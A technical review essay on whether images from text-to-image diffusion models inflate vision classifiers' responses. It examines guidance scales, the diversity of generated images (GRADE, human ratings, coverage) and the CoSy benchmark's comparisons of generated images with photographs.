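Generated pictures could outscore photographs on Inception Score before anyone used guidance. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Users of BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet classes, could "truncate" the random numbers by drawing them only from the middle of their usual range. This made each picture better but the set less varied. Ho and Salimans list a version of BigGAN with an Inception Score of 124.5 and an FID of 5.7. At the truncation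 level that gives the highest Inception Score, the Inception Score is 253 and the FID is 25.

Truncation only leaves out unusual inputs, yet it raised the score well above the photographs' 148. This makes it more plausible that guided pictures score highly partly because unusual images are missing.

Nothing equivalent worked for diffusion models at first. Reducing the noise during sampling, for instance, made the pictures blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol solved this with classifier guidance, which exposed their results to an objection.

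### The adversarial objection

A classifier's confidence is easy to raise artificially. Barratt and Sharma took pictures from a GAN and repeatedly changed every pixel slightly, in whichever direction raised the classifier's probability for a chosen class. The pictures looked no more natural afterwards, but their Inception Score reached 900. The same procedure starting from random noise reached 986. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial, and they score far higher than photographs without depicting anything better.

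Ho and Salimans suspected that classifier guidance does something similar, but their method raises the Inception Score without using a classifier's gradient. They add that their sampler's direction is generally not the gradient of any classifier, because training doesn't force the difference between the network's two predictions to be a gradient.

This is a good answer to the objection that the sampler attacks Inception directly, but it doesn't show that the extra confidence comes only from better or more typical pictures.

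Guidance still involves an implicit classifier, the one that inspired the method. If the predictions were perfect, guidance would follow this classifier's gradient, so a guided sample moves roughly towards pictures to which the classifier gives a high probability. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) derives the same gradient and uses it deliberately to train a one-step generator. In the ImageNet experiment, the generator and Inception learned from the same photographs and labels, so they could have picked up the same shortcuts. If both treat a certain background texture as a sure sign of a tench, guidance could add more of that texture and raise Inception's confidence.

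*Adversarial Flow Models* similarly argues that many of the techniques that made GANs work are effectively classifier guidance. The success of truncation therefore isn't completely independent evidence either.

Choosing models and settings by their Inception Score can also favour adversarial pictures, even when the sampler uses no gradient. Barratt and Sharma warn of this, but they expect a significant effect only if researchers continue the practice for a long time.

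Copying would be a simpler explanation, because Inception was trained on ImageNet's training photographs and a generator that reproduced them would get an excellent score. Dhariwal and Nichol compared a handful of their classifier-guided pictures with the closest real photographs and found no copies.

Generated pictures seem to carry traces that people overlook. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) trained networks to tell real pictures from generated ones, and most were right more than 98% of the time, even for generators with a low FID. A unit could in principle respond to such traces, but the result doesn't indicate whether they would raise or lower its response.

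Some of the effect may arise simply because the object is larger and so easier to classify. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that guidance towards a class made the object larger and more dominant in the picture. The evidence is only visual, from two pictures each of a tench, a butterfly and an electric guitar, and it concerns classifier guidance.

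### Other classifiers and generators

Shared shortcuts are less of a worry when the classifier is different and the generators didn't learn from ImageNet's labels. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used ready-made text-to-image models to generate 50 pictures for each ImageNet class, then had a vision transformer classify them. They measured recognisability with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, computed for each class and averaged over the classes.

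When Stable Diffusion is prompted with just the class name, recognisability rises from 0.50 at $g = 1.5$ to 0.73 at $g = 4$ and 0.79 at $g = 10$. It also rises with guidance for Imagen, another diffusion model, and for Muse, which is not a diffusion model. So the increase doesn't depend on Inception or on one kind of generator.

There is no sign here that the classifier recognizes generated pictures better than photographs, since it labels 86.2% of real photographs correctly, though the comparison is loose because accuracy and F1 are different measures. Fan and colleagues point out that the generators can't draw some of the concepts, and those classes lower the average however clear the others are. F1 also depends only on which class the classifier ranks first, so it doesn't change when confidence in that class rises from 60% to 99%, whereas the Inception Score can.

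The wording of the prompt affects recognisability about as much as guidance does. At $g = 2$, recognisability is 0.32 when a language model turns the class name into a sentence, and 0.62 when the prompt adds a dictionary description to the name. A score from a generate-and-compare test may therefore depend on the prompt template as well as the description.

*Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) likewise found generated pictures that were harder to recognise. A network trained on ImageNet photographs correctly labelled 59.2% of one set of Stable Diffusion pictures, but only 50.9% of another set in which each picture had its own prompt to increase variety. *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (2023) tested guidance scales from 1 to 10 and found that precision generally rises with guidance but can drop at excessive values, probably because of artefacts.

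Recognisable pictures can also be poor examples of their class. Fan and colleagues trained new classifiers on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion pictures and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 48% with pictures made at $g = 1.5$ and 26% with pictures made at $g = 10$, although the second set was much easier to recognise. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) similarly compared scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10, and a scale of 2 gave the best classifier. Newer work on guidance tends to report results like these, or FID. Few published studies seem to measure a classifier's confidence or raw responses across guidance scales for the generators of 2025 and 2026.

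### Why confidence is not the same as response

Even the Inception results don't establish inflation, because inflation concerns a unit's raw response and the Inception Score uses probabilities. A classifier computes these by exponentiating every raw output and dividing each result by their sum, so each probability depends on all the outputs. Suppose a photograph of a mug produces raw outputs of 10 for mug and 9 for bowl, with everything else negligible. The probability of "mug" is then 73%. If a guided picture produces 8 for mug and 3 for bowl, the probability is over 99%, although the mug unit's own response has fallen. A picture would have this effect just by looking less like a bowl. Comparing raw outputs, as Kopf and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

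Output units are also a special case. Training pushes each of them to respond to any evidence for its label, so a clearer picture of the class should activate it more strongly. Hidden units are not trained to match the descriptions people give them. For example, one of the ImageNet-based captions that Fan and colleagues use as prompts is "Tench, a man holding a fish". A hidden unit that responds to hands could be mistaken for a tench unit if enough of the photographs show anglers. If guided pictures show a large fish alone, the output unit for tench may respond more strongly than it does to photographs, while the hidden unit hardly responds at all.

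## How little generated images of one concept vary

A generate-and-compare test can also mislead when the generated pictures are all alike. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 70% of the world's mugs. Among 50 varied pictures, about 35 will activate it, and the tester will see that some mugs don't. If the generator draws the same mug 50 times, there is a 70% chance that every picture activates the unit, and "coffee mug" then looks fully sufficient. (There is also a 30% chance that none of them does, so repetition can sink a good description too.)

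### Counting attributes

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures variety through attributes that people can name, such as the shape of a cookie. For each concept, the language model GPT-4o writes six prompts that don't specify its attributes, three with familiar settings and three with odd ones, such as a volcano crater. The image generator makes 100 pictures from each prompt. GPT-4o also lists about four attributes of the concept, each as a question with a set of possible answers. It then answers the questions for every picture and matches its answers to the list. The count excludes pictures without a matching answer, most of which don't show the concept at all.

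The score for each attribute is the entropy of the answers, divided by the highest entropy possible:

$$\hat{H}=\frac{-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v)}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of pictures with answer $v$, and $k$ is the number of answers on the list. The score is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all $k$ answers are equally common. With six shapes on the list, a set of cookies that is 98% round and 2% square scores about 0.05. An even split between round and square scores only 0.39, because the other four shapes never appear.

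Rassin and colleagues applied this method to 12 generators, 100 concepts and 405 pairs of a concept and an attribute, using 720,000 pictures. To check GPT-4o, they showed each of 1,000 pictures to three crowd workers, and it agreed with the majority on 90.2% of them. No generator had an average score above 0.64. In their best-known example, 98% of the generated cookies are round, so a unit for round things could pass as a cookie unit. In pictures from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), 99.6% of detectives are men.

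| Generator | Score, six prompts pooled | Score, single prompt | Single-prompt cases where one answer covers at least 80% of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 51% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 57% |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.58 | 0.45 | 57% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 69% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.48 | 0.36 | 67% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 70% |

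Kopf and colleagues used SDXL with one fixed prompt, so the single-prompt figures are more relevant to their test. One answer dominates in more than half of the cases.

Larger generators scored lower (a correlation of −0.7 between size and score), as did generators that included the requested concept more often. Rassin and colleagues don't claim that size is the cause, since the 12 generators also differed in design and training data.

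A similar pattern appears in newer systems. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six generators 150 abstract Chinese words and collected three pictures per word from each. GPT-Image-2 expressed the words best by a wide margin, and its pictures varied least. It repeatedly drew freedom as a bird in flight and marriage as wedding rings and hearts. Three pictures per word is a small sample, and the study compared the generators only with each other.

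### What people see

People find variety hard to judge unless they know which kind to look for. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that used pairs of image sets with a known correct ranking. Raters who compared sets of eight pictures without a named attribute were right 26.7% of the time, about chance. Naming the attribute raised this to 53.3%, and asking raters to first count the different values in each set, such as the number of colours, raised it to 77.9%.

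The main study used this counting version on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and colour. Each of five generators produced 20 pictures per prompt, which Albuquerque and colleagues combined into ten random sets of eight. Five raters judged each side-by-side comparison, and they agreed closely. Including pilots, the project collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people. For each pair of generators, the team counted how many concepts each one won and tested whether the split differed from 50–50.

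Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, since neither was significantly worse than any other generator. DALL·E 3 was significantly better than only Imagen 2.5. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 weren't significantly better than any other generator.

Albuquerque and colleagues see this as progress from older generators to newer ones, whereas the scores in the table above mostly fall. The two studies have no generator in common, so both could be right. The human ranking also doesn't compare generated images with photographs, so even Imagen 3's images could be much less varied than photographs.

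### Are photographs any more varied?

A generator that matched real-world frequencies perfectly would still score well below 1 on many attributes in *GRADE*. For example, one question is about the species of a bear, and a perfect score would require sun bears to appear as often as grizzlies.

Rassin and colleagues compared three older versions of Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection of captioned web images on which those versions had trained. For each of 50 pairs of a concept and an attribute, they found up to 150 captions that mention the concept but don't specify the attribute, and generated 20 pictures from each caption. The web images scored 0.64 or 0.65 for diversity, and the generated pictures scored 0.62 to 0.68. The proportions of each attribute value were also similar, and changing the value in 10 to 13% of the pictures would have made them match. Pictures generated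 from new prompts instead of LAION's captions scored 0.58 to 0.68.

These generators barely narrowed the named attributes. For example, nearly all picnic baskets are wicker in both sets, and tablecloths are rarely stained or damaged in either. Chipped mugs may be as rare in captioned web images as in generated ones. However, pooling images from many captions hides any repetition within a single prompt, and a tester who uses one template gets all of it.

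Comparing the overall appearance of the pictures gives a different result. For the same 50 pairs, Rassin and colleagues also generated one picture for each of 115 captions and compared it with the web images, using features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. About 90% of the generated pictures were close to some web image, but only 12 to 15% of the web images had a generated picture close to them. (The second figure is also called recall, but it is unrelated to the recall of a description.) With features from the Inception network, the second figure was 35 to 49%. The exact numbers are unreliable because the sets are small and the results depend heavily on the choice of features. Still, both kinds of features suggest that the web images spread into regions of feature space that the generated pictures don't reach. A vision unit may well respond to these differences,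 even if nobody would list them as attributes.

*ReGain* (2026) reports a case where generated images were about as varied as photographs. It used 30 generators, each fine-tuned on photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. For five images of each subject, made at $g = 7.5$, the average distance between CLIP features was 0.140, compared with 0.142 for the photographs. Strong guidance therefore doesn't always reduce variety. But photographs of one dog can vary much less than photographs of dogs in general, so there was less variety to lose.

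### How much of it is guidance

The most direct way to measure the effect of guidance is to change only the guidance scale, as Fan and colleagues did in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion with prompts that combine the class name with a caption of an ImageNet photograph. Diversity is the standard deviation of a classifier's features within a class, averaged over the classes. The last column shows how accurately a new classifier, trained only on the generated images, classifies real photographs.

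| Guidance scale $g$ | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 54.1% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 51.1% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 47.0% |
| 7.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 33.6% |

Diversity falls by about a fifth, mostly before $g = 4$. Accuracy hardly changes at first, then drops steeply when diversity has almost stopped falling. Lost diversity, at least as measured here, therefore can't be the main reason strongly guided images are such poor training material. The distorted colours and shapes that strong guidance can produce may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

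Some guidance can be worthwhile even though it reduces diversity. With Imagen, accuracy rose from 58.5% without guidance to 61.5% at $g = 1.5$, while diversity fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) later repeated parts of this sweep in *Breaking the Lock-in*, without training classifiers. They compared the usual guidance with lower guidance ($g = 2$) for three recent generators, using prompts from ImageNet and from the photo collection MS-COCO. In all six comparisons, lower guidance raised the share of real images with a generated image nearby. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 on ImageNet, this share rose from 26% to 51%.

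They also report the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of completely different pictures that would be as diverse as the set. It rose in five of the six comparisons, for example from 1.71 to 2.05, apparently for the ten pictures from each prompt. The score is a rough guide at best, since Albuquerque and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements of diversity about 65% of the time, even with the most suitable image features.

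Guidance clearly causes much of the narrowness, but at $g = 2$ about half of the real images still had no generated picture nearby. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the remaining narrowness in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They compared 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025, all at guidance 2.0. From each one they made 100,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on real photographs.

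A classifier trained on photographs correctly classified 73.0% of test photographs. Accuracy on photographs was lower for classifiers trained on pictures generated with only the class name as a prompt. It was 45.5% with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with FLUX.1-dev (2024), and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). Yet the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was right on 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image. It had learned that generator's version of each class, which most photographs did not match.

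The guidance setting never changed, so higher guidance can't explain this decline, although the same setting may affect one generator more than another. Accuracy on photographs also depends on more than variety. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through SDXL's image compressor and back before training, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.7%, even though the scenes were exactly the same. They found that newer generators also have trouble with fine texture.

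### Other causes

Rassin and colleagues blame the captions in the training data. People consider a banana's yellow colour obvious, so they rarely mention it in captions. A generator trained on pictures captioned "banana" therefore learns to draw yellow ones when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. The close match with LAION fits this explanation, but nobody tested it by changing the captions and retraining a generator. The explanation also accounts only for variety that the web images lack. It doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX score so much lower than the older versions.

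The effect of prompt wording is much easier to isolate, because a tester can change the wording without changing the generator or the guidance. Fan and colleagues found that at $g = 7.5$, diversity was 0.54 with bare class names and 0.63 with captions added. The captions recovered about half of the diversity that the class-name pictures had lost between $g = 2$ and $g = 7.5$. Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote captions from real photographs, and these also helped the newest generators in their study. Such captions carry over some of the photographs' variety, which a tester who starts from the words "coffee mug" doesn't have. *Diversify, Don’t Fine-Tune* (2023) warns that a fixed prompt format, such as the one Kopf and colleagues use, leads to redundant pictures.

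More variety isn't always better. The most diverse prompts Fan and colleagues tried, sentences written by a language model, scored 0.85 at $g = 2$, but they also had the lowest recognisability. Some of that variety probably came from pictures that didn't show the concept clearly.

Distillation trains a fast generator to produce in a few steps what the original produces in many. Comparing the two removes most other differences, since both start from the same network. In the attribute scores above, SDXL-Turbo is well below SDXL, but SDXL-LCM, distilled by another method, scores almost the same as SDXL. FLUX.1-schnell, also distilled, scores slightly above FLUX.1-dev. Images from the distilled versions were worse training material in all three pairs that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested. Accuracy fell from 30.5% to 10.3% for SDXL and from 28.2% to 15.0% for the large version of Stable Diffusion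 3.5, but only from 19.3% to 16.1% for FLUX. Some kinds of distillation seem to reduce variety a lot and others very little. The comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of distillation, because distilled versions also run with fewer steps and sometimes with other default settings.

Preference tuning, which is further training on pictures that people liked, is another plausible cause of this low variation. If most people prefer a centred object against a soft background, a tuned generator will produce more images like that. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe newer generators as collapsing towards a narrow, aesthetic range, with the main object in the centre and the background often plain or blurred. But newer generators also differ from older ones in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning. That would require comparing the same generator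 before and after tuning, with the same prompts and guidance.

Kwon and colleagues looked inside the network for a cause of this low variation. A generator like Stable Diffusion 3 represents a partly generated image as a grid of patches, with a long list of numbers for each patch. The researchers ran the same prompt from 100 different starting noises and split the representation into its average over all patches and the remainder. Early in sampling, the average was nearly the same for every starting noise. It made up 51.2% of the representation's total energy.

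Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the averaging that the network learns in training. While the picture is still almost pure noise, the predicted average covers everything that fits the prompt, so it is the same for every starting noise. These early steps also fix the layout, so the pictures become alike before their differences can develop. To test this explanation, they weakened the shared average during the first 15 to 20% of sampling. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 on ImageNet, the share of real images with a generated picture nearby rose from 26% to 65%, more than with $g = 2$, while the share of generated pictures close to a real image fell from 86% to 81%. This is good evidence that the shared average contributes to the problem, but it doesn't fully separate that cause from guidance, which acts on the same early steps.

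### Narrow sets and typical sets

Generated images of a concept can vary little without being typical of it. For example, a generator could draw 50 nearly identical square mugs with two handles, and every measure of diversity would be low even though such mugs are unusual.

Some generators repeat an unusual picture because someone gave them a hidden trigger, such as a rare character, that redirects the output to a target chosen in advance. In *On the Fairness, Diversity and Reliability of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) treat very low diversity as a warning sign of such a trigger. But they add that some concepts, such as elephants and polar bears, produce similar pictures anyway, so low diversity alone doesn't show that a generator has a trigger.

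Ambiguous words can have a similar effect by accident. *Diversify, Don’t Fine-Tune* gives the example of "crane", where a request for the bird can produce pictures of the machine. Each picture might show a typical machine, but the set would be useless for testing a description in which "crane" means the bird.

Wang and colleagues use the term "prototype collapse" when a generator relies on a few ways of depicting a word. They measure how similar the pictures are to each other, so repeated pictures of birds for the word "freedom" count as collapse whether or not birds are the usual way to depict it.

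Measuring how typical generated images are requires comparing them with real photographs, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues have two measures for this. Coverage is the share of photographs with at least one generated image nearby. Density counts how many generated images fall close to photographs, so it is high when they cluster where photographs are common. High density with low coverage means that the generated images vary little but resemble ordinary photographs. Low values of both mean that the generated images lie far from the photographs.

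Many of the generators whose images made poor training data had high density and low coverage when the prompt was just a class name. Classifiers trained on photographs also recognised pictures more easily as generators got newer. Both results fit the idea of a prototypical image. SDXL, however, was among the generators with low density and low coverage, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that it tends to produce stylised, artistic pictures when the prompt is vague. Kopf and colleagues used SDXL to make the pictures they call prototypical, but their prompt asks for a realistic photo, which may partly counter this tendency. They also measured how similar the images of one concept are as part of their checks on classifier units.

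## CoSy: classifier units compared on generated and natural images

Before using CoSy to grade descriptions of hidden units, Kopf and colleagues tested it on the output units of ImageNet classifiers, whose correct descriptions are already known. One of their checks compares generated images with photographs of the same class, which directly measures inflation.

CoSy used three convolutional networks (ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each classifier, it picked 50 of the 1,000 classes at random and generated 50 images per class. It then recorded how strongly each class's output unit responded to the generated images and to photographs of the class.

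To put the classes on one scale, CoSy calculated MAD between the generated images and photographs of each class, using the photographs in place of the usual assorted controls. For the mug class, for example, a value of 0 means that generated and photographed mugs produce the same average response.

In all four classifiers, the median response was slightly higher for generated images than for photographs. Kopf and colleagues call the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it. They also plotted the individual responses of ResNet18's "coffee mug" unit. The responses to generated and photographed mugs overlap heavily, with those to generated mugs slightly higher. They conclude that the difference does not affect their framework.

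However, "within one standard deviation" is a weak test of whether inflation is real. The standard deviation here measures how much the classes differ from each other, and the standard error of the average over 50 classes is about seven times smaller. Suppose the average difference were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.8. Zero would lie within one standard deviation, but the average would be 3.5 standard errors above zero, which would rarely happen by chance. A small but real inflation fits the result at least as well as no inflation does. All four classifiers lean the same way, which adds some support for inflation, but they learned from the same photographs, so they aren't four independent experiments.

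The wide spread also means that the generated images probably produced weaker responses than the photographs for a fair number of classes.

### What random labels can rule out

Kopf and colleagues support their conclusion with a second experiment. They scored each of 50 output units twice, once with images generated from its correct label and once with images generated from a randomly chosen label. The controls were assorted ImageNet photographs, as in the normal test.

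| Classifier | AUC, correct label | AUC, random label | MAD, correct label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The random-label scores are strong evidence that generated images don't carry some trace, such as an unnaturally smooth texture, that raises a unit's response whatever the picture shows. Such a trace would make random labels score above chance. If it added half a standard deviation to every response to a generated image, for example, the MAD for random labels would be about 0.5. The observed averages are all below 0.1, and each average, taken over 50 units, is uncertain by only about 0.1 to 0.15.

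(The AUCs slightly below 0.5 probably mean nothing. When Kopf and colleagues repeated the experiment, the random labels scored between 0.49 and 0.52.)

But random labels can't detect inflation that depends on the concept. If the generator draws mugs with unusually clear handles, the mug unit will respond more strongly to them than to photographed mugs. Its pictures of turtles won't raise the mug unit's activation, so the random label will still score at chance. Most of the accounts of guidance described earlier predict this concept-dependent inflation.

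The repeat of the experiment gives some indirect evidence of how strongly the units respond to photographs of their own class. In a balanced set of controls, one photograph in every thousand shows the unit's own class. When Kopf and colleagues left these photographs out, the MAD for correct labels rose in all four classifiers. This is expected, because a few very strong responses among the controls increase the standard deviation that MAD divides by. The stronger those responses are, the more MAD should rise when they are removed.

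Write $M$ for the MAD of the generated images without the class photographs among the controls, and $T$ for the average response to those photographs on the same scale. Putting the photographs back among the controls changes the MAD to roughly

$$\frac{M-0.001\,T}{\sqrt{1+0.001\,T^2}}$$

If photographs and generated images of a class produced equal responses, $T$ would equal $M$. The third column below is calculated from the formula on that assumption.

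| Classifier | MAD without class photographs | Expected with them, if $T = M$ | Reported with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6.59 | 6.44 | 6.46 |
| DenseNet161 | 7.33 | 7.13 | 7.11 |
| GoogLeNet | 8.01 | 7.76 | 7.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 13.12 |

The agreement is close. If the photographs had produced only half the response of the generated images, the expected values would have been 6.55 for ResNet18 and 14.3 for ViT-B/16. The calculation treats all 50 units as average and assumes that the generated images were the same both times, so it could easily miss a difference of 10%. Still, it suggests that any inflation of these output units' responses is small compared with the gap between images of the class and all other images.

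### Where inflation would have room to show

Output units are poorly suited to detecting an effect on AUC, because the correct labels already score 0.98 or 0.99 out of a possible 1.

Generated images have much more room to raise the AUC of hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit's responses to controls and to photographs of a concept both have a standard deviation of 1, and its responses to the photographs average 1 higher. If the responses are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.76. Generated images that raised the average by another 0.5 would increase the AUC to 0.86, enough to make a mediocre description look fairly good. Adding 0.5 to a lead of 6.5 would not visibly change the AUC.

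The benchmark is meant to score hidden units, and Kopf and colleagues applied it to 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. They compared descriptions from MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that picks the dataset label with the highest AUC on labelled images. Average AUCs for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and average MADs from 1.29 to 4.98. For the ViT-B/16 units, INVERT had a higher average MAD than CLIP-Dissect, at 1.67 to 1.29. An inflation of half a standard deviation in only one method's scores would be enough to reverse that order.

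The inflation probably differs between methods, because they use different words and a generator draws some words much better than others, so it could change their ranking. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this problem for MILAN, whose average AUC never exceeds 0.65. They think its low scores are probably due in large part to phrases like "white areas", which a text-to-image model struggles to draw. A photograph with large white areas might activate the unit well. The generated images would then make the description look worse than it is, while concrete nouns benefit from clear, typical pictures.

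The same difficulty affects Kopf and colleagues' finding that descriptions of units in early layers score lower. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and a low score could mean that the description is wrong or that the generator drew an object instead of the pattern described. Wrong descriptions are at least part of the reason, since the paper shows examples in which the methods attribute complex concepts to units that seem to detect something simpler.

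Kopf and colleagues also tested only one guidance scale, which their paper does not state. The slight inflation they found therefore can't be placed on the curves that Ho and Salimans or Fan and colleagues measured, and it is unclear whether a different scale would have removed or doubled it. They didn't compare responses across prompts either, although "close up" describes a large object in the middle of the frame, which would help a classifier even without guidance.

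### A prompt chosen for its closeness to photographs

They chose that prompt from five candidates in a separate test. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they generated 50 images from each prompt with SDXL and with Stable Cascade, another open text-to-image model. They measured how similar the images were to photographs of the same class, using the cosine similarity between CLIP features, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. An appendix gives the average similarity among the generated images.

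| Prompt | SDXL, to photographs | SDXL, among themselves | Stable Cascade, to photographs | Stable Cascade, among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [concept] | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| a painting of [concept] | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| photo of [concept] | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| realistic photo of [concept] | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| realistic photo of a close up of [concept] | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

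The chosen prompt scores 0.01 better than plain "photo of", with a standard deviation of 0.08. By raw pixel distance, "photo of" is very slightly closer to the photographs. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, "photo of" also scores better on CLIP similarity, and Kopf and colleagues use it there. On ImageNet, the chosen prompt produces the least varied images of any SDXL prompt in exchange for its small gain in closeness.

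That may be more than a coincidence, since typical images score higher on average similarity to photographs. If all the arrows have length 1, the average similarity between two sets is the dot product of their average arrows. It is therefore highest when every generated image's arrow points in the same direction as the photographs' average arrow. Suppose photographs of mugs had an average similarity of 0.64 to each other. A fresh set of mug photographs would score 0.64 against them, but 50 copies of one picture whose arrow points in that average direction would score 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Choosing prompts by this measure favours a single, very typical mug over a representative sample of mugs.

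Kopf and colleagues write that images of one concept should ideally be "somewhat similar yet slightly varied", and note that Stable Cascade offers less variety than SDXL. But their table doesn't compare photographs with each other, so we can't tell whether a similarity of 0.89 reflects severe narrowing or none.

The other figures only loosely constrain the missing value, the average similarity of the photographs to each other. Since the generated images have an average similarity of 0.89 among themselves and 0.72 to the photographs, the missing value could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 1. If it is near 0.57, the generated images point in the same average direction as the photographs and differ only in being much more alike, so "prototypical" would be the right name for them. If it is near 0.89, the generated images are as varied as the photographs but centred somewhere else, showing a different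 sort of mug or a different style of picture. Something other than a lack of variety would then have to explain the inflation.

Other work suggests that generated images vary less than photographs. *Forte* (2024) plots images of golden retrievers in CLIP's feature space, reduced to its main directions. Photographs spread the most and images generated from the class name the least. The paper also includes photographs altered with a diffusion model, which moved towards the crowded regions of the plot as the alteration became stronger. A prototypical set would show this pattern, but the evidence is a visual judgement about one breed of dog.

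*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) comes closer to supplying the missing row, because it measures activity inside a vision network. It uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that separate images of a concept from other images. Directions computed from different small sets of images vary slightly, and they vary less as the sets grow. At every set size, directions from generated images agreed with each other more than directions from photographs did. The paper attributes this to the generators' failure to capture the natural diversity of concepts. Since the directions come from the network's own activity, the result also suggests that vision units can register the lost variety.

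Kopf and colleagues also tested whether scores depend on the random seed used to generate the images. They generated images of six classes from ten seeds each, and the average AUCs all fell between 0.992 and 1.000. Beer bottles had the most varied images (an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the other five classes), the lowest AUC and the largest changes between seeds. Six classes are too few to establish a pattern, but this result would be expected if more varied images include bottles that are harder to recognise. The stability of the scores helps when comparing two descriptions with one generator, but this test can't detect a bias that the generator repeats at every seed.

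### Broader words, equally similar images

"Animal" covers far more than "pug", so a fair set of test images for "animal" should vary far more. Kopf and colleagues checked whether generated images vary this way. They started from two ImageNet classes, "ladybug" and "pug", and moved up WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, through increasingly general terms to "entity". At each level they generated 50 images and measured how similar the images were to each other.

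CoSy found no correlation between how general a word was and how similar the images generated from it were. The test was small, with two starting points whose upper levels overlap, and some of the most general words are strange things to ask a generator to draw. Still, the result raises a concern about how broad descriptions are evaluated. If a generator asked for an animal tends to draw dogs, the pet unit in Oikarinen and colleagues' example would pass as an animal unit.

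To explain this, Kopf and colleagues suggest that the "temperature" of the diffusion model affects similarity more than the breadth of the prompt does. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling and is a standard setting in language models but not in diffusion models, and they don't say which setting they mean. The guidance scale is the obvious candidate. Fan and colleagues' sweep shows that it matters, but nobody seems to have tested whether broad words produce more varied images at low guidance.

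### Hidden units in later work

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on hidden units, and its results point in the opposite direction. Generated counterparts of scene photographs usually produced weaker responses than the photographs did.

Sen Sarma and colleagues mainly used an InceptionV3 network trained to recognise scenes from the SUN2012 collection, and studied the 64 units of its last hidden layer. An automatic procedure proposed labels for the units from the objects annotated in photographs. The researchers then tested the labels on images from the web. 25 units met their main criterion, which required at least 80% of the images showing the labelled concept to activate the unit. The "bathtub" unit, for example, had an average activation of 4.69 on images of bathtubs and 0.75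 on other images.

For each test photograph, they prompted SDXL for a realistic photo of the same type of scene with the same listed objects, at a guidance scale of 6.5. They made a second counterpart by giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 the photograph and a prompt, and this image kept much of the photograph's layout. The comparison most relevant to inflation uses the units whose label matches an object in the photograph and leaves out pairs in which either image produced no response.

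| Network and photographs | Generator | Input to the generator | Pairs with a stronger response to the photograph | Average drop from photograph to generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | SDXL | text | 66% | 0.74 |
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | text and photograph | 74% | 1.20 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | SDXL | text | 72% | 1.38 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | text and photograph | 54% | 0.41 |
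| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | FLUX.1-dev | text | 69% | 1.05 |
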